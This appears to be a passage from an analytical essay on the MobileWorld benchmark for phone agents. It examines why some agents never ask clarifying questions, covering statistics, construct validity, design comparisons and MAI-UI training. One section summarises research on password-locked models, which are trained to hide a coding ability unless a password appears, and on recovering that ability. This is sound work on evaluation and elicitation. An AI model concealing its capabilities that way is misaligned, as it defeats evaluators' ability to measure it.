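The first four rows are harder to dismiss as bad luck when taken together. The four models should have solved about 23 tasks in total, but they solved 8. Multiplying the chances of each result would be wrong, because the models faced the same tasks and three of them are closely related, but bad luck in all four is still much less likely than bad luck in one. The clarification tasks probably were harder for these models, though the totals don't show why.

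The calculations also account only for chance variation in which tasks the benchmark contains. They treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, although annotators wrote them by hand. Each published score seems to come from a single run, and some scores differ slightly within the paper. In an appendix, Kong and colleagues report 64.4% for the GPT-5 framework and 40.0% for the Claude framework on the 45 clarification tasks, one more success each than in the main results.

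Many benchmarks leave out uncertainty, as MobileWorld does. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The simulated user

A clarification score also depends on who answers the agent's questions, and MobileWorld's simulated user might be too helpful. If an agent asks a vague question, such as "Can you tell me more?", a person might ask what information it needs. The simulated user could well reply with Kevin's full email address, because it has little other information to give.

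It might also be too narrow, because an agent may reasonably ask about something the annotators did not foresee. In the calendar task, for example, the simulated user named a meeting to delete but never answered the question about the repeating event. Kong and colleagues do not report checking the simulated user's replies against those of real people.

Such flaws can only affect agents that ask questions. They might partly explain why Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS and GELab-Zero-4B solved so few clarification tasks relative to the number of questions they asked, but they can't explain the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B, which never asked any.

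### The agents that asked nothing

The strongest evidence against the view that the scores largely reflect the test is that these two models asked no questions over 45 tasks, and Qwen3-VL-8B asked almost none. The number of questions a model asks does not depend on the checking programs, the denominators or how well the model handles a screen once it has the missing fact.

The sample is also large enough in this case. If a model asks a question in a fraction $q$ of such tasks, the chance of seeing none in 45 tasks is $(1-q)^{45}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ is above 6.4%. Either model, run in the same way, is therefore unlikely to ask in more than about one task in 16.

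Trouble navigating the screen probably accounts for some of the silent runs, as a sceptic might argue, but hardly for all 90. An agent has to use the screen before it can discover that anything is missing. To learn that Kevin's address isn't on the phone, it must open the contacts app and search, and a model that solves 12.8% of GUI-only tasks may fail before it gets that far. But GELab-Zero-4B, which solves only 16.1% of GUI-only tasks, still asked roughly 17 questions in the tasks where the silent runs occurred.

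The silence is therefore real behavior that needs an explanation. But the evidence comes from only three sizes of one model, so it is narrower than the word "collapse" implies.

### From not asking to being unable to ask

A model that never asks may be unable to recognise that a fact is missing. It may also recognise the gap and continue anyway, or not understand that `ask_user` is meant for such cases. Kong and colleagues write of "fundamental deficiencies", which is a claim about the agents' abilities as well as their behaviour.

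Cognitive scientists have long worried about this step. They distinguish competence, which is what a creature knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply it to machines as well. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They probably drop toys because they control their hands poorly.

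A failure can also reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone concludes that a creature's failure is much stronger evidence of a missing ability when the test removes the more superficial obstacles.

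The GUI-Owl and UI-Venus models have no action for asking, much as a chimpanzee cannot form English sounds, so Kong and colleagues were right to leave them out of the clarification tasks. Qwen3-VL did receive a way to ask, but only as an extra entry in its list of actions, whereas Nim the chimpanzee had years of lessons. An agent with long practice in tapping and typing may ignore an unfamiliar action even if it understands the instruction.

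The prompts may have added to the difference between the groups. The planner prompt for the three frameworks lists `ask_user` and includes a rule to use it whenever the agent thinks it lacks the information to complete the task. Kong and colleagues report adding the action for Qwen3-VL but do not say whether they added the rule. If they didn't, the frameworks had a hint that Qwen3-VL lacked. The hint would not explain everything, because the Gemini framework had it and still asked nothing in at least 29 of the 45 tasks.

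One of Firestone's cases about image recognition is similar. Many image classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant, whereas people go by the shape and call it a cat. The classifiers appeared unable to use shape, but they began to do so after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture was no guide to the right label. In another case, nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, even after training on such problems. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain that failure, and Firestone takes it to be a real limitation.

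### What a clarification score measures

Test designers discuss the same problem under the name "construct validity". A construct is something no one can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or, here, the ability to notice and fill a gap in an instruction. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the construct.

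Their advice is to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". To solve a MobileWorld clarification task, an agent has to do at least five things:

1. notice that a fact is missing;
2. choose to ask rather than guess;
3. put the right question in the right format;
4. make use of the reply;
5. complete the rest of the task on the screen.

A failure at any of these gives a score of 0. For tests of this kind, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the secondary skills separately, so that a low overall score is not attributed to the wrong skill. For example, if a reasoning test also requires general knowledge, its designers should first check whether the model has that knowledge.

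*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity means that different measurements of one construct agree with each other, and discriminant validity means that the pattern of agreement distinguishes that construct from others. Among the five end-to-end models, clarification scores do poorly on the second check because they rank the models in almost the same order as the GUI-only scores do, with Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS first and Qwen3-VL-8B last. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the clarification scores in this group could mostly reflect skill at using a GUI.

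Among the three frameworks, Gemini's GUI-only and clarification scores don't match, which suggests that clarification tasks do measure something separate from GUI skill in agents that are good enough at using a GUI.

### Drawing out a hidden ability

If a low score may hide an ability, researchers need a way to bring it out, which they call elicitation. The easiest method is a better prompt. They could give Qwen3-VL the rule from the planner prompt, or show it one example of a well-chosen question. They could also show it the instruction and ask in plain text what information is missing, without requiring it to choose an action. A model that answers correctly can recognise the gap, even if it doesn't ask about it when operating a phone.

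Even if a model still failed after better prompting, it might have the capability. According to *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024), a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do so. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as a translation task with a dictionary attached, does not count. On this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may yet find a prompt that works.

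They tested another method, fine-tuning, on models whose abilities they had hidden themselves. In the coding version, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could write good code to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it looked like a weak programmer. The researchers then tried to recover the ability through further training that didn't use the password.

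For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. A model that scores like a much weaker one may therefore need only a few examples to do far better.

The equivalent for MobileWorld would be to train Qwen3-VL on a few runs in which an agent asks a sensible question, and then test it on different incomplete tasks. If it then asked about the right things, it probably already had most of the necessary ability.

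This has two difficulties. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the ability was there because they had hidden it. With an ordinary model, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it, and the number of examples needed is only a rough guide. They also warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to bring out than theirs. In their own experiments, models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through later fine-tuning.

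Reinforcement learning is less reliable. In the password experiments, it often recovered the ability when the locked model still produced some good answers, but failed when the model produced none to reward. Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-235B never asked for clarification in 45 tasks, so they would give it very little to reward.

### The missing comparison

A much simpler experiment would show how much of a low clarification score is due to the missing fact. Researchers could run every clarification task with both the annotator's original, complete instruction and the incomplete one, keeping the phone, apps and checking program the same. For example, the agent would be told to email kevin_zhang@example.com in one run and Kevin in the other. Kong and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Their experiment without the `ask_user` action is evidence that the agents needed the deleted fact, but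 it does not show whether they could have finished the tasks with it.

A third version could keep the instruction incomplete but tell the agent that something is missing and that it should ask. This table uses invented numbers to show how the results would distinguish three agents with the same MobileWorld score.

| Tasks solved out of 45 (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
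| Complete instruction | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| Incomplete instruction, as in MobileWorld | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Incomplete instruction, and the agent learns that it should ask | 2 | 3 | 22 |

All three agents score 4.4% on the benchmark. Agent A can barely do these tasks even with full information, so its low score is very little evidence of how well it asks for clarification. Agent B can do many of them but cannot get the missing fact from the user, even after a reminder. Agent C can ask a good question and use the reply, but only when prompted. Only Agents B and C have a problem with clarification, and they would need different remedies.

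Pairing the tasks also makes a small sample more informative, because each task serves as its own control and only tasks with different results in the two versions matter. Suppose that Agent B solves 24 tasks only with the complete instruction and one task only with the incomplete one. If the missing fact made no difference, the agent would be equally likely to solve either version of each of these 25 tasks, and a split this lopsided would occur about once in a million times. Agent A's results might split two to one, which would not be evidence that the missing fact made a difference.

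The complete versions would also reveal whether an agent asks a question in every task, needed or not. Such an agent could do well on clarification tasks without noticing any gaps, but it would also ask needless questions when the instructions were complete.

The existing results give some idea of what the comparison would show. The GPT-5 framework scored higher on clarification tasks than on GUI-only ones (62.2% against 54.0%), and so did Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS. So for an agent that asks, the rest of a clarification task is probably no harder than a GUI-only task. If the same is true for Qwen3-VL-235B, complete instructions would raise its successes from 2 to about 6. Perfect questioning could therefore add only about four successes, too few to learn much from its success rate about whether it asks.

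The Gemini framework has far more to gain. At its GUI-only success rate of 55.6%, it would have completed about 25 of the 45 tasks, but it completed 11. In the success rates, the clearest sign that an agent failed to ask therefore comes from a planner-executor framework, not an end-to-end model.

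## The view that the end-to-end design is at fault

The best framework solved 51.7% of all tasks, while the best end-to-end model solved 20.9% on the same benchmark. Small samples and hard tasks do not explain this large gap, and Kong and colleagues attribute the end-to-end agents' weakness to "current architectures". Their team later ran some of the same general models without a second model, and the results suggested that the design was not the main cause.

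### The case for the framework

Even the weakest of the three frameworks scored 43.8%, more than twice as high as the best end-to-end model, so the gap is not due to one outstanding framework.

The end-to-end design also plausibly lowers scores by limiting which models researchers can use. A planner only has to describe the button to press, so researchers can use any strong general model, even one that is bad at giving coordinates. An end-to-end agent needs a single model that both reasons well and taps accurately.

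New actions are also easy to add to a framework. Kong and colleagues described `ask_user` and `mcp_call` in the planner's prompt, and the general models could use both without further training. When they added the same actions to Qwen3-VL, it hardly ever asked a question and got many tool names and parameters wrong. A defender of the view can fairly say that the end-to-end agents lacked more than the definitions of these two actions.

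Kong and colleagues also credit the planners' advanced reasoning. This explanation combines the claim that a better reasoner makes a better agent, which would be true in either design, with the claim that splitting the work between two models helps. Only the second claim is a criticism of end-to-end agents.

### Network, action space and division of labour

In machine learning, "architecture" usually means the neural network itself, such as how many layers it has and how it combines images with text. MobileWorld provides no evidence that the network is at fault. Planners and end-to-end agents are both vision-language models, and Kong and colleagues did not compare different networks given the same training. MAI-UI is Qwen3-VL with further training, and its largest version scored 51.1% on clarification tasks, so this kind of network can evidently be trained to ask for clarification.

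"Architecture" may also refer to the action space. Kong and colleagues seem to use it this way when they write that most end-to-end models "lack the architectural support for tool integration". This limit is real, since GUI-Owl cannot ask for Kevin's address however good its model is.

But an end-to-end agent can have actions for asking the user and calling tools. Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS and GELab-Zero-4B already had a way to ask. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from the Alibaba team behind MAI-UI, describes a single model that can tap, ask the user, call external services and run text commands. A framework can also lack a way to ask. When Kong and colleagues removed `ask_user`, the clarification scores fell to zero.

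The remaining difference is the division of labour between planner and executor, the only feature that separates the two designs by definition. It has little to do with clarification, because the executor only handles clicks, and the planner asks questions and calls tools without it.

The executor could still raise a clarification score indirectly. More accurate taps help the agent reach the contacts app and later finish the email, and a planner that doesn't have to produce coordinates may reason better about the instruction. But the lack of these benefits is unlikely to explain why two Qwen3-VL models asked no questions in 45 tasks.

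### Different designs with different models

Researchers would have to run the same model in both designs to measure the effect of the division of labour. In the original experiment, no main model appeared in both groups. The planners were three of the strongest general models of the time, while the nine end-to-end models were mostly much smaller, six with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

The 31-point gap between the best systems therefore reflects both design and model, and the original results cannot separate the two effects. The results do show that the model matters a great deal. The three frameworks had the same design, prompt and executor, but their clarification scores ranged from 24.4% to 62.2%. This 38-point spread is larger than the gap Kong and colleagues set out to explain.

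### The same models without an executor

A few months after releasing the benchmark, the MobileWorld team published a blog post with scores for five general models working end to end. By then, many general models could locate screen elements themselves. The post is undated, but its GUI-only scores were on the official leaderboard by 24 May 2026, when Gu, Jiang and colleagues copied the leaderboard for *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026).

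These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model | Developer | GUI-only | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 63.2 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 51.3 | 29.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 42.7 | 54.4 |

All five models beat every end-to-end model in the original experiment on GUI-only tasks, and all but Gemini did so on clarification tasks. Seed 2.0 Pro completed 27 of 44 clarification tasks (61.4%), practically the same as the GPT-5 framework's 28 of 45. The end-to-end design clearly does not always produce scores below 10%.

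The MobileWorld blog reports an overall score of 62.7% for Seed 2.0 Pro, "surpassing the best agentic framework", but this comparison overstates the lead. The 62.7% matches 101 successes in 161 tasks, a total that excludes the 40 tool-use tasks, while the GPT-5 framework's 51.7% includes them. On GUI-only and clarification tasks alone, the framework scored about 56%, so Seed 2.0 Pro's lead is closer to 6 points than 11.

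Two of the five models had also served as planners, which allows a direct comparison of the designs:

| Model and design | GUI-only | Clarification | Clarification tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, framework | 47.8 | 37.8 | 17 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, end to end | 47.8 | 38.6 | 17 of 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, framework | 55.6 | 24.4 | 11 of 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, end to end | 51.3 | 29.5 | 13 of 44 |

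Without the executor, Gemini solved about five fewer GUI-only tasks and two more clarification tasks. Claude's results did not change. If the division of labour caused most of the original gap, both models should have done far worse without the executor.

With so few tasks, a moderate effect could still be hiding. The standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ tasks, is

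$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

This gives about 10 points for Claude's clarification scores and 9 for Gemini's. On average, the two models did 3 points better end to end, with a 95% interval from 11 points worse to 17 points better. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples when they are mostly the same tasks. The framework may therefore help somewhat with clarification, but hardly enough to explain the gap between GPT-5's 62.2% and Qwen3-VL's 0 to 6.7%.

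The follow-up also complicates the claim about advanced reasoning. If the same reasoning ability determined scores on both GUI-only and clarification tasks, the models should rank in roughly the same order on both. But Qwen3.5 ranked last on GUI-only tasks and second on clarification tasks, and Gemini did the reverse. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.1, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Five models are a small sample, and GUI-only tasks also test tapping and memory, but good reasoning about screens evidently does not guarantee good clarification scores.

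### Weaknesses of the comparison

MobileWorld needs a separate adapter for each model to convert its output into the harness's format. Gemini gives coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 and Kimi on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude gives pixels and needs the screenshot resized to 1280 × 720. For a "Send" button at (985, 2210) on a screen 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high, Gemini's correct answer is (912, 921). If the harness treated these coordinates as pixels, it would tap less than halfway down the screen, and the model would appear unable to find a button it had located correctly.

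Such details can change scores a lot. In a guide to grounding tests, the same team reports settings that close gaps of up to 33 points. The best number of past screenshots to include in the history also differs between models. The follow-up scores therefore partly measure how well the team configured each model. So do the original experiment's scores for the nine end-to-end models, whose official code the researchers had to adapt.

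The tasks may have changed as well, since the leaderboard's task counts differ slightly from the paper's. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a paper by outside researchers, reports that eight shopping tasks in the benchmark failed in every run of every model because the app never produced the record that the checking program needed. If that fault affects only some installations, it could change a score by more than the five tasks that separate Gemini's GUI-only scores.

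Claude's results are especially suspect. Its GUI-only score is 47.8% in both designs, which is odd because 56 successes in 117 tasks would round to 47.9%. It also solved 17 clarification tasks in both designs. These matches may be a coincidence, or the team may have copied the older results into the new table. If the results were copied, only Gemini's comparison would count, and its clarification result alone is compatible with anything from 13 points worse to 24 points better without the executor.

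The most serious omission is GPT-5, the planner in the best framework. The team did not test it end-to-end because of its "relatively weak grounding capabilities". This probably tilts the comparison towards the end-to-end design, since a model that has trouble finding buttons gains most from an executor. The results table also has no tool-use column, so the follow-up cannot show whether frameworks are better at calling tools.

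### Later models

OpenAI's newer models no longer seem to need a framework to score well on GUI-only tasks. GPT-5.5, working end to end, scored 62.4% on these tasks in the May leaderboard, while the GPT-5 framework had scored 54.0%. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and *Trace2World* (2026) lists 74.4% for Kimi K3. Because these models differ from the original planners, their scores don't isolate the effect of the design.

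Two model upgrades come closer to isolating the model's effect, because the design stayed the same. The MobileWorld team found that on the 161 tasks without tool use, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 15.5 points higher than Opus 4.6, and Kimi K2.6 scored 9.3 points higher than K2.5.

The team's summary doesn't break these gains down by task type, but the leaderboard allows an estimate. Claude's overall gain of 15.5 points corresponds to 25 more solved tasks. Its GUI-only score rose from 44.5% to 56.4%, which accounts for 14 of them. The other 11 are clarification tasks, a gain of 25 points on the 44 tasks of that type. The same arithmetic gives Kimi 8 more clarification tasks, or 18 points. Both estimates assume that the leaderboard and the summary describe the same runs.

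According to the team, the largest source of improvement in both cases was that the newer models broke out of loops, in which an agent repeats an action that isn't working. An agent stuck in a loop fails a clarification task even if it has already asked the right question, so some of the gain on these tasks may be unrelated to asking questions.

### When the set-up does matter

The software around a model can still matter, especially for weaker models. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B solved 57.2% of a set of phone tasks in a framework of several cooperating agents, 17.1 percentage points more than in a simple loop that reacts to each screen. The framework also added planning and self-checking, so the gain may not come from dividing the work among agents.

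Adding more parts did not always help. A world model predicts what the screen will show after an action. Every version of it added to the multi-agent framework lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score, by between 2 and 6 points. Sometimes the agent chose a correct tap, but the world model wrongly predicted that nothing would change.

Gu and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing the screen with a command line, through which coding agents type text commands to the phone and read text back. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 solved 51.9% of MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks this way, compared with 56.4% for the same model working from screenshots on the leaderboard. The two set-ups also differ in their prompts, and 16 of the 117 tasks appear to be impossible by command line alone.

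Replacing the model made a bigger difference. In Terminus-2, a simple harness, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 36.2% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.7 solved 16.8%.

### General and GUI-specialised models

The original results may therefore reflect the difference between general models and models specialised for operating screens. Gu and colleagues' copy of the leaderboard groups models this way and gives AndroidWorld scores for some of them. Every model in this table works end to end. Scores are in per cent and drops in percentage points.

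| Model | Group | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld GUI-only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 56.0 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Seed 1.8 | General | 70.7 | 52.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 63.7 | 12.8 | 50.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Specialised | 69.8 | 43.9 | 25.9 |
| MAI-UI-235B | Specialised | 76.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
| Step-GUI-8B | Specialised | 67.7 | 16.1 | 51.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | Specialised | 77.6 | 17.1 | 60.5 |

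Among models with the same end-to-end design, the drop in score from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld ranges from 8 to 61 points. UI-Venus-1.5 scores almost 22 points higher than Claude on AndroidWorld but 31 points lower on MobileWorld. The specialised models mostly drop further, as one would expect if their extra training had taught them skills that transfer poorly to longer tasks in other apps.

The leaderboard figures look fairly dependable. Gu and colleagues reran GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, MAI-UI-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B three times each on MobileWorld, and each model's average came within 1.5 points of its published score.

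But the grouping has exceptions on both sides. Qwen3-VL-235B counts as a general model but drops about as far as the specialised Step-GUI-8B. Under the standard 50-step limit, a specialised model with only 27 billion parameters has the highest GUI-only score in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, 82.1%, which is 8.9 points above the best general model listed there. The model's developers, who work at the company that built the benchmark, reported that score themselves.

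They also say they deliberately preserved the model's general abilities during GUI training. On their tests, it matched the Qwen model it started from on general reasoning and beat it on agentic tasks, while other GUI-specialised models did significantly worse on both. If that is right, specialisation hurts an agent mainly when it weakens abilities the original model had. The 82.1% comes only from GUI-only tasks, though, so it does not measure whether the agent asks the user when an instruction is incomplete.

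## The view that the agents were never trained for these tasks

Developers usually train GUI agents on complete instructions that the agent can carry out through the screen alone, so the correct next step is always a tap, a scroll or some typing. On this view, an agent that has seen many thousands of these steps and no questions will keep tapping when an address is missing, and the remedy is to train it on examples of asking. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this when they built MAI-UI by training Qwen3-VL, which had asked almost no questions, on such examples.

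### What a model learns from recordings without questions

Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded action more likely. Suppose that at each step the model gives every action $j$ on its list a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If $a$ is the recorded action, training reduces the loss $L = -\log \pi_a$. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

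$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \pi_j - \mathbb{1}[j = a]$$

where the last term is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for all others. Training moves each score against its slope, so the recorded action's score rises and every other score falls in proportion to that action's probability. If asking is never the recorded action, its score falls at every step. An agent that would at first have asked 5% of the time asks less and less, although the push weakens as the probability shrinks. (A real model writes its action as a string of tokens and keeps no separate score for each action, but the same pressure acts on the tokens that spell `ask_user`.)

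The rules "never ask" and "ask only when a fact is missing" also fit the recordings equally well, because no fact is ever missing in them. The recordings therefore do not determine which rule the model should learn. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task does not help either, because it cannot reward a question the agent never asks.

This view fits some of the nine end-to-end models in the MobileWorld experiment better than others. The GUI-Owl and UI-Venus models had no action for asking the user a question, so their developers can't have trained them to use one. GELab-Zero-4B and Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS had one, and their developers presumably trained them on it, yet GELab-Zero-4B solved only three of the 45 clarification tasks. Qwen3-VL is the most useful case, because Kong and colleagues added the asking action to its list of actions only for the experiment.

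### How MAI-UI learned to ask and to call tools

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL in four stages. They first fine-tuned it on finding screen elements and then on recordings of phone tasks. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, one for finding elements and one for whole tasks on live emulators. The examples of asking and of calling tools came in at the second stage. For asking, the procedure was as follows:

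1. The team wrote a task and deliberately left out a critical fact.
2. A human annotator or an existing agent worked through the task on an emulator until it reached a step that needed the fact, and there issued an `ask_user` action.
3. The question went to a synthetic user, a language model whose prompt contained the missing fact. It replied briefly with the fact or a correction, or declined to answer.
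4. The question and the reply went into the history, and the annotator or agent continued, so that the recording also showed how to use the answer.

Some recordings contain a single question and others several rounds. In one demonstration of the finished agent, the user asks it to send the résumés downloaded in the past month to "my HR colleague". The agent has neither the colleague's address nor any text for the email, so it asks for both and then sends the message.

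For tool calls, the team designed tasks that needed an external tool or became easier with one. The recordings contain the tool's specification, the parameters of the call, the reply and the screen actions that followed. The team kept only recordings in which the agent picked the right tool. In one example, the agent has received the addresses of two flats by text message and must send a friend the one with the shorter drive to the office. A maps tool gives both driving times directly, which saves the agent from copying addresses between two apps.

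The team mixed these recordings with ordinary ones and trained a first model on them. The later rounds, in which the model learned from its own good attempts, are known as rejection sampling. The training set for round $t+1$ is

$$D^{(t+1)} = D_{\text{RS}}^{(t+1)} \cup D_{\text{synthesis}}$$

where $D_{\text{RS}}^{(t+1)}$ holds the current model's own good attempts and $D_{\text{synthesis}}$ holds new recordings from annotators and other agents.

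The second part matters most for an action that the model never uses. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p = 0.2$, its chance of succeeding at least once in $N = 8$ attempts, called pass@$N$, is 83%. It therefore usually has a good attempt to learn from, and training on that attempt raises $p$. If $p = 0$, it never has one, however large $N$ is. Zhou and colleagues likewise say that training on the model's own attempts brings its single-attempt success rate closer to pass@$N$, while new recordings raise pass@$N$ itself. A model that never asks clarifying questions therefore needs examples of them from another source before it can learn from its own attempts.

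In the final stage, the agent practised in more than 35 apps. The team sorted the practice tasks by how often the current model solved them and moved gradually from easy to hard. They describe adding examples of asking and tool use only for the supervised stage, so it is unclear whether any practice tasks required the agent to ask a question.

### Scores before and after training

The table compares each MAI-UI model with the Qwen3-VL model of the same size. Scores are success rates on MobileWorld in per cent.

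| Model | GUI-only | Clarification | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 27.5 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| MAI-UI-32B | 36.2 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 12.8 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| MAI-UI-235B | 39.7 | 51.1 | 37.5 | 41.7 |

In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues swap two of the largest model's scores, giving 37.5% for clarification and 51.1% for tool use. Their results table correctly gives 51.1% for clarification, which is 23 of 45 tasks, and 37.5% for tool use, which is 15 of 40. The swapped scores don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks. The gains they state in the introduction, 32.1 and 18.7 points over the best earlier end-to-end models, also match only the order in the table.

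The scores are rough because there are so few tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for 23 successes out of 45 is about 37% to 65%, but that is far above the interval for Qwen3-VL-235B, 1% to 15%. The same network, with no added parameters, went from completing almost none of the clarification tasks to completing about half.

Some of this gain comes from better handling of the screen, because the GUI-only score also rose, by a factor of 3.1. The same increase would have raised Qwen3-VL-235B's two clarification successes and two tool-use successes to about six each, but MAI-UI solved 23 and 15. The estimate is crude, partly because a better agent also reaches more of the screens where a gap becomes visible, and partly because Qwen3-VL-235B solved its two clarification tasks without asking anything. The two UI-Venus models, which had no way to ask in Kong and colleagues' experiment, also scored 2.3%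 and 4.7% in Zhou and colleagues' table. An agent therefore seems to score a few per cent without asking.

The clarification score also rose with model size. It more than doubled from 8B to 32B, while the GUI-only score rose by about a third. A larger model may learn more from the same examples of asking for clarification, but the team also gave the two larger models additional real-world recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

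### Teachability and transfer

The results show that developers can teach the behaviour to a model that lacked it. MobileWorld is a poor test of whether MAI-UI would ask equally well in other apps, about other kinds of missing facts or with a less cooperative user, because the model's training resembled the benchmark so closely.

Ten of the eleven people who wrote the MAI-UI report also wrote the MobileWorld paper. The training tasks were made in nearly the same way as the benchmark's tasks. The training apps include Mattermost, Mastodon and the shop software Mall4Uni, which Zhou and colleagues also list as part of MobileWorld. The three training tools they name are Amap, GitHub and "Stockstart", apparently a stock-market service. MobileWorld's servers for maps, GitHub and Chinese stock data provide 57 of its 64 tools. It is unclear from the two reports whether the training used the same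 server software. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a check for training tasks that closely resemble test tasks.

This training is legitimate, since developers who want an agent to ask questions have to train it on something, and the apps are reasonable substitutes for popular commercial ones. But an agent that has practised in the benchmark's apps, with a simulated user built in the same way, would probably do well there even if it had learned only a narrow rule, such as asking for an address whenever it finds nothing in the contacts app.

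A breakdown of the tool-use score would already provide some evidence about transfer. If MAI-UI had no practice with MobileWorld's servers for scientific papers and document processing, researchers could compare its success on those tasks with its success on the rest. For clarification, they could write new incomplete tasks in apps outside the training set. They would have to start with a smaller model, since *MAI-UI*, the project's web page, lists only the 2B and 8B versions as open.

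The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of the added data. The team could have trained a second copy of Qwen3-VL on everything except the recordings with questions and tool calls, described both actions in its prompt, and run it on the same tasks. The difference in scores would then be the effect of those recordings. Zhou and colleagues report several ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient at a time, but these test reinforcement learning. In one, the 8B model improved from 64.7% to 70.7% with their full method and only to 66.5% with a standard version of the algorithm. They measured all of these on AndroidWorld, where no task requires a question or an external tool.

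Their success rates also don't show how often MAI-UI asks unnecessary questions, which training on recordings full of questions could well encourage.

### Rare actions in Qwen-UI-Agent

The same team's next agent, Qwen-UI-Agent, appeared in July 2026. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives a score of 82.1% on GUI-only tasks but no scores for clarification or tool-use tasks. Those scores would have provided more evidence, because the team built the agent's mobile training environment on MobileWorld's, which supports questions and tool calls. The agent's list of actions also includes both `ask_user` and `api_call`, a general action for calling external services. With 100 steps instead of 50, the 27B model solved 100 of the 117 GUI-only tasks instead of 96.

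The team's analysis of the agent's mistakes is better evidence. They found six recurring kinds of wrong action. In one, the agent used a common action, such as a click, instead of a rare but important one, such as `ask_user`. An agent that lacked training on the rare actions would be expected to make this mistake. Clicks, drags, typing and other frequent actions made up 80.1% of the original data, and all the rare ones made up 19.9%.

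The team tried to correct this with what they call action RL, a form of reinforcement learning that scores single steps and not whole tasks. The reward for the action at step $t$ is

$$r_t = F_t\,\bigl[\,C_t\,(\alpha + \beta Q_t) - \gamma S_t - \delta L_t\,\bigr]$$

In words:

- $F_t$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise.
- $C_t$ measures whether the agent chose the right type of action.
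- $Q_t$ measures the quality of the details, such as the position of a tap or the wording of a text.
- $S_t$ and $L_t$ are penalties for wrong actions of a sensitive kind and for repetition.
- $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are weights that set how much each part counts.

Suppose the right action at some step is to ask for Kevin's address. An agent that asks gets credit immediately for choosing the right type of action, even if its question is clumsy, and more credit if the question is good. With a reward only at the end of the task, the question would earn nothing if the agent later mistyped the address.

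The team also raised the share of rare actions in this training data to about 40%. The average reward, as a percentage, changed as follows:

| Actions | Before action RL | After action RL |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 88.3 | 92.3 |
| Rare | 71.5 | 77.9 |

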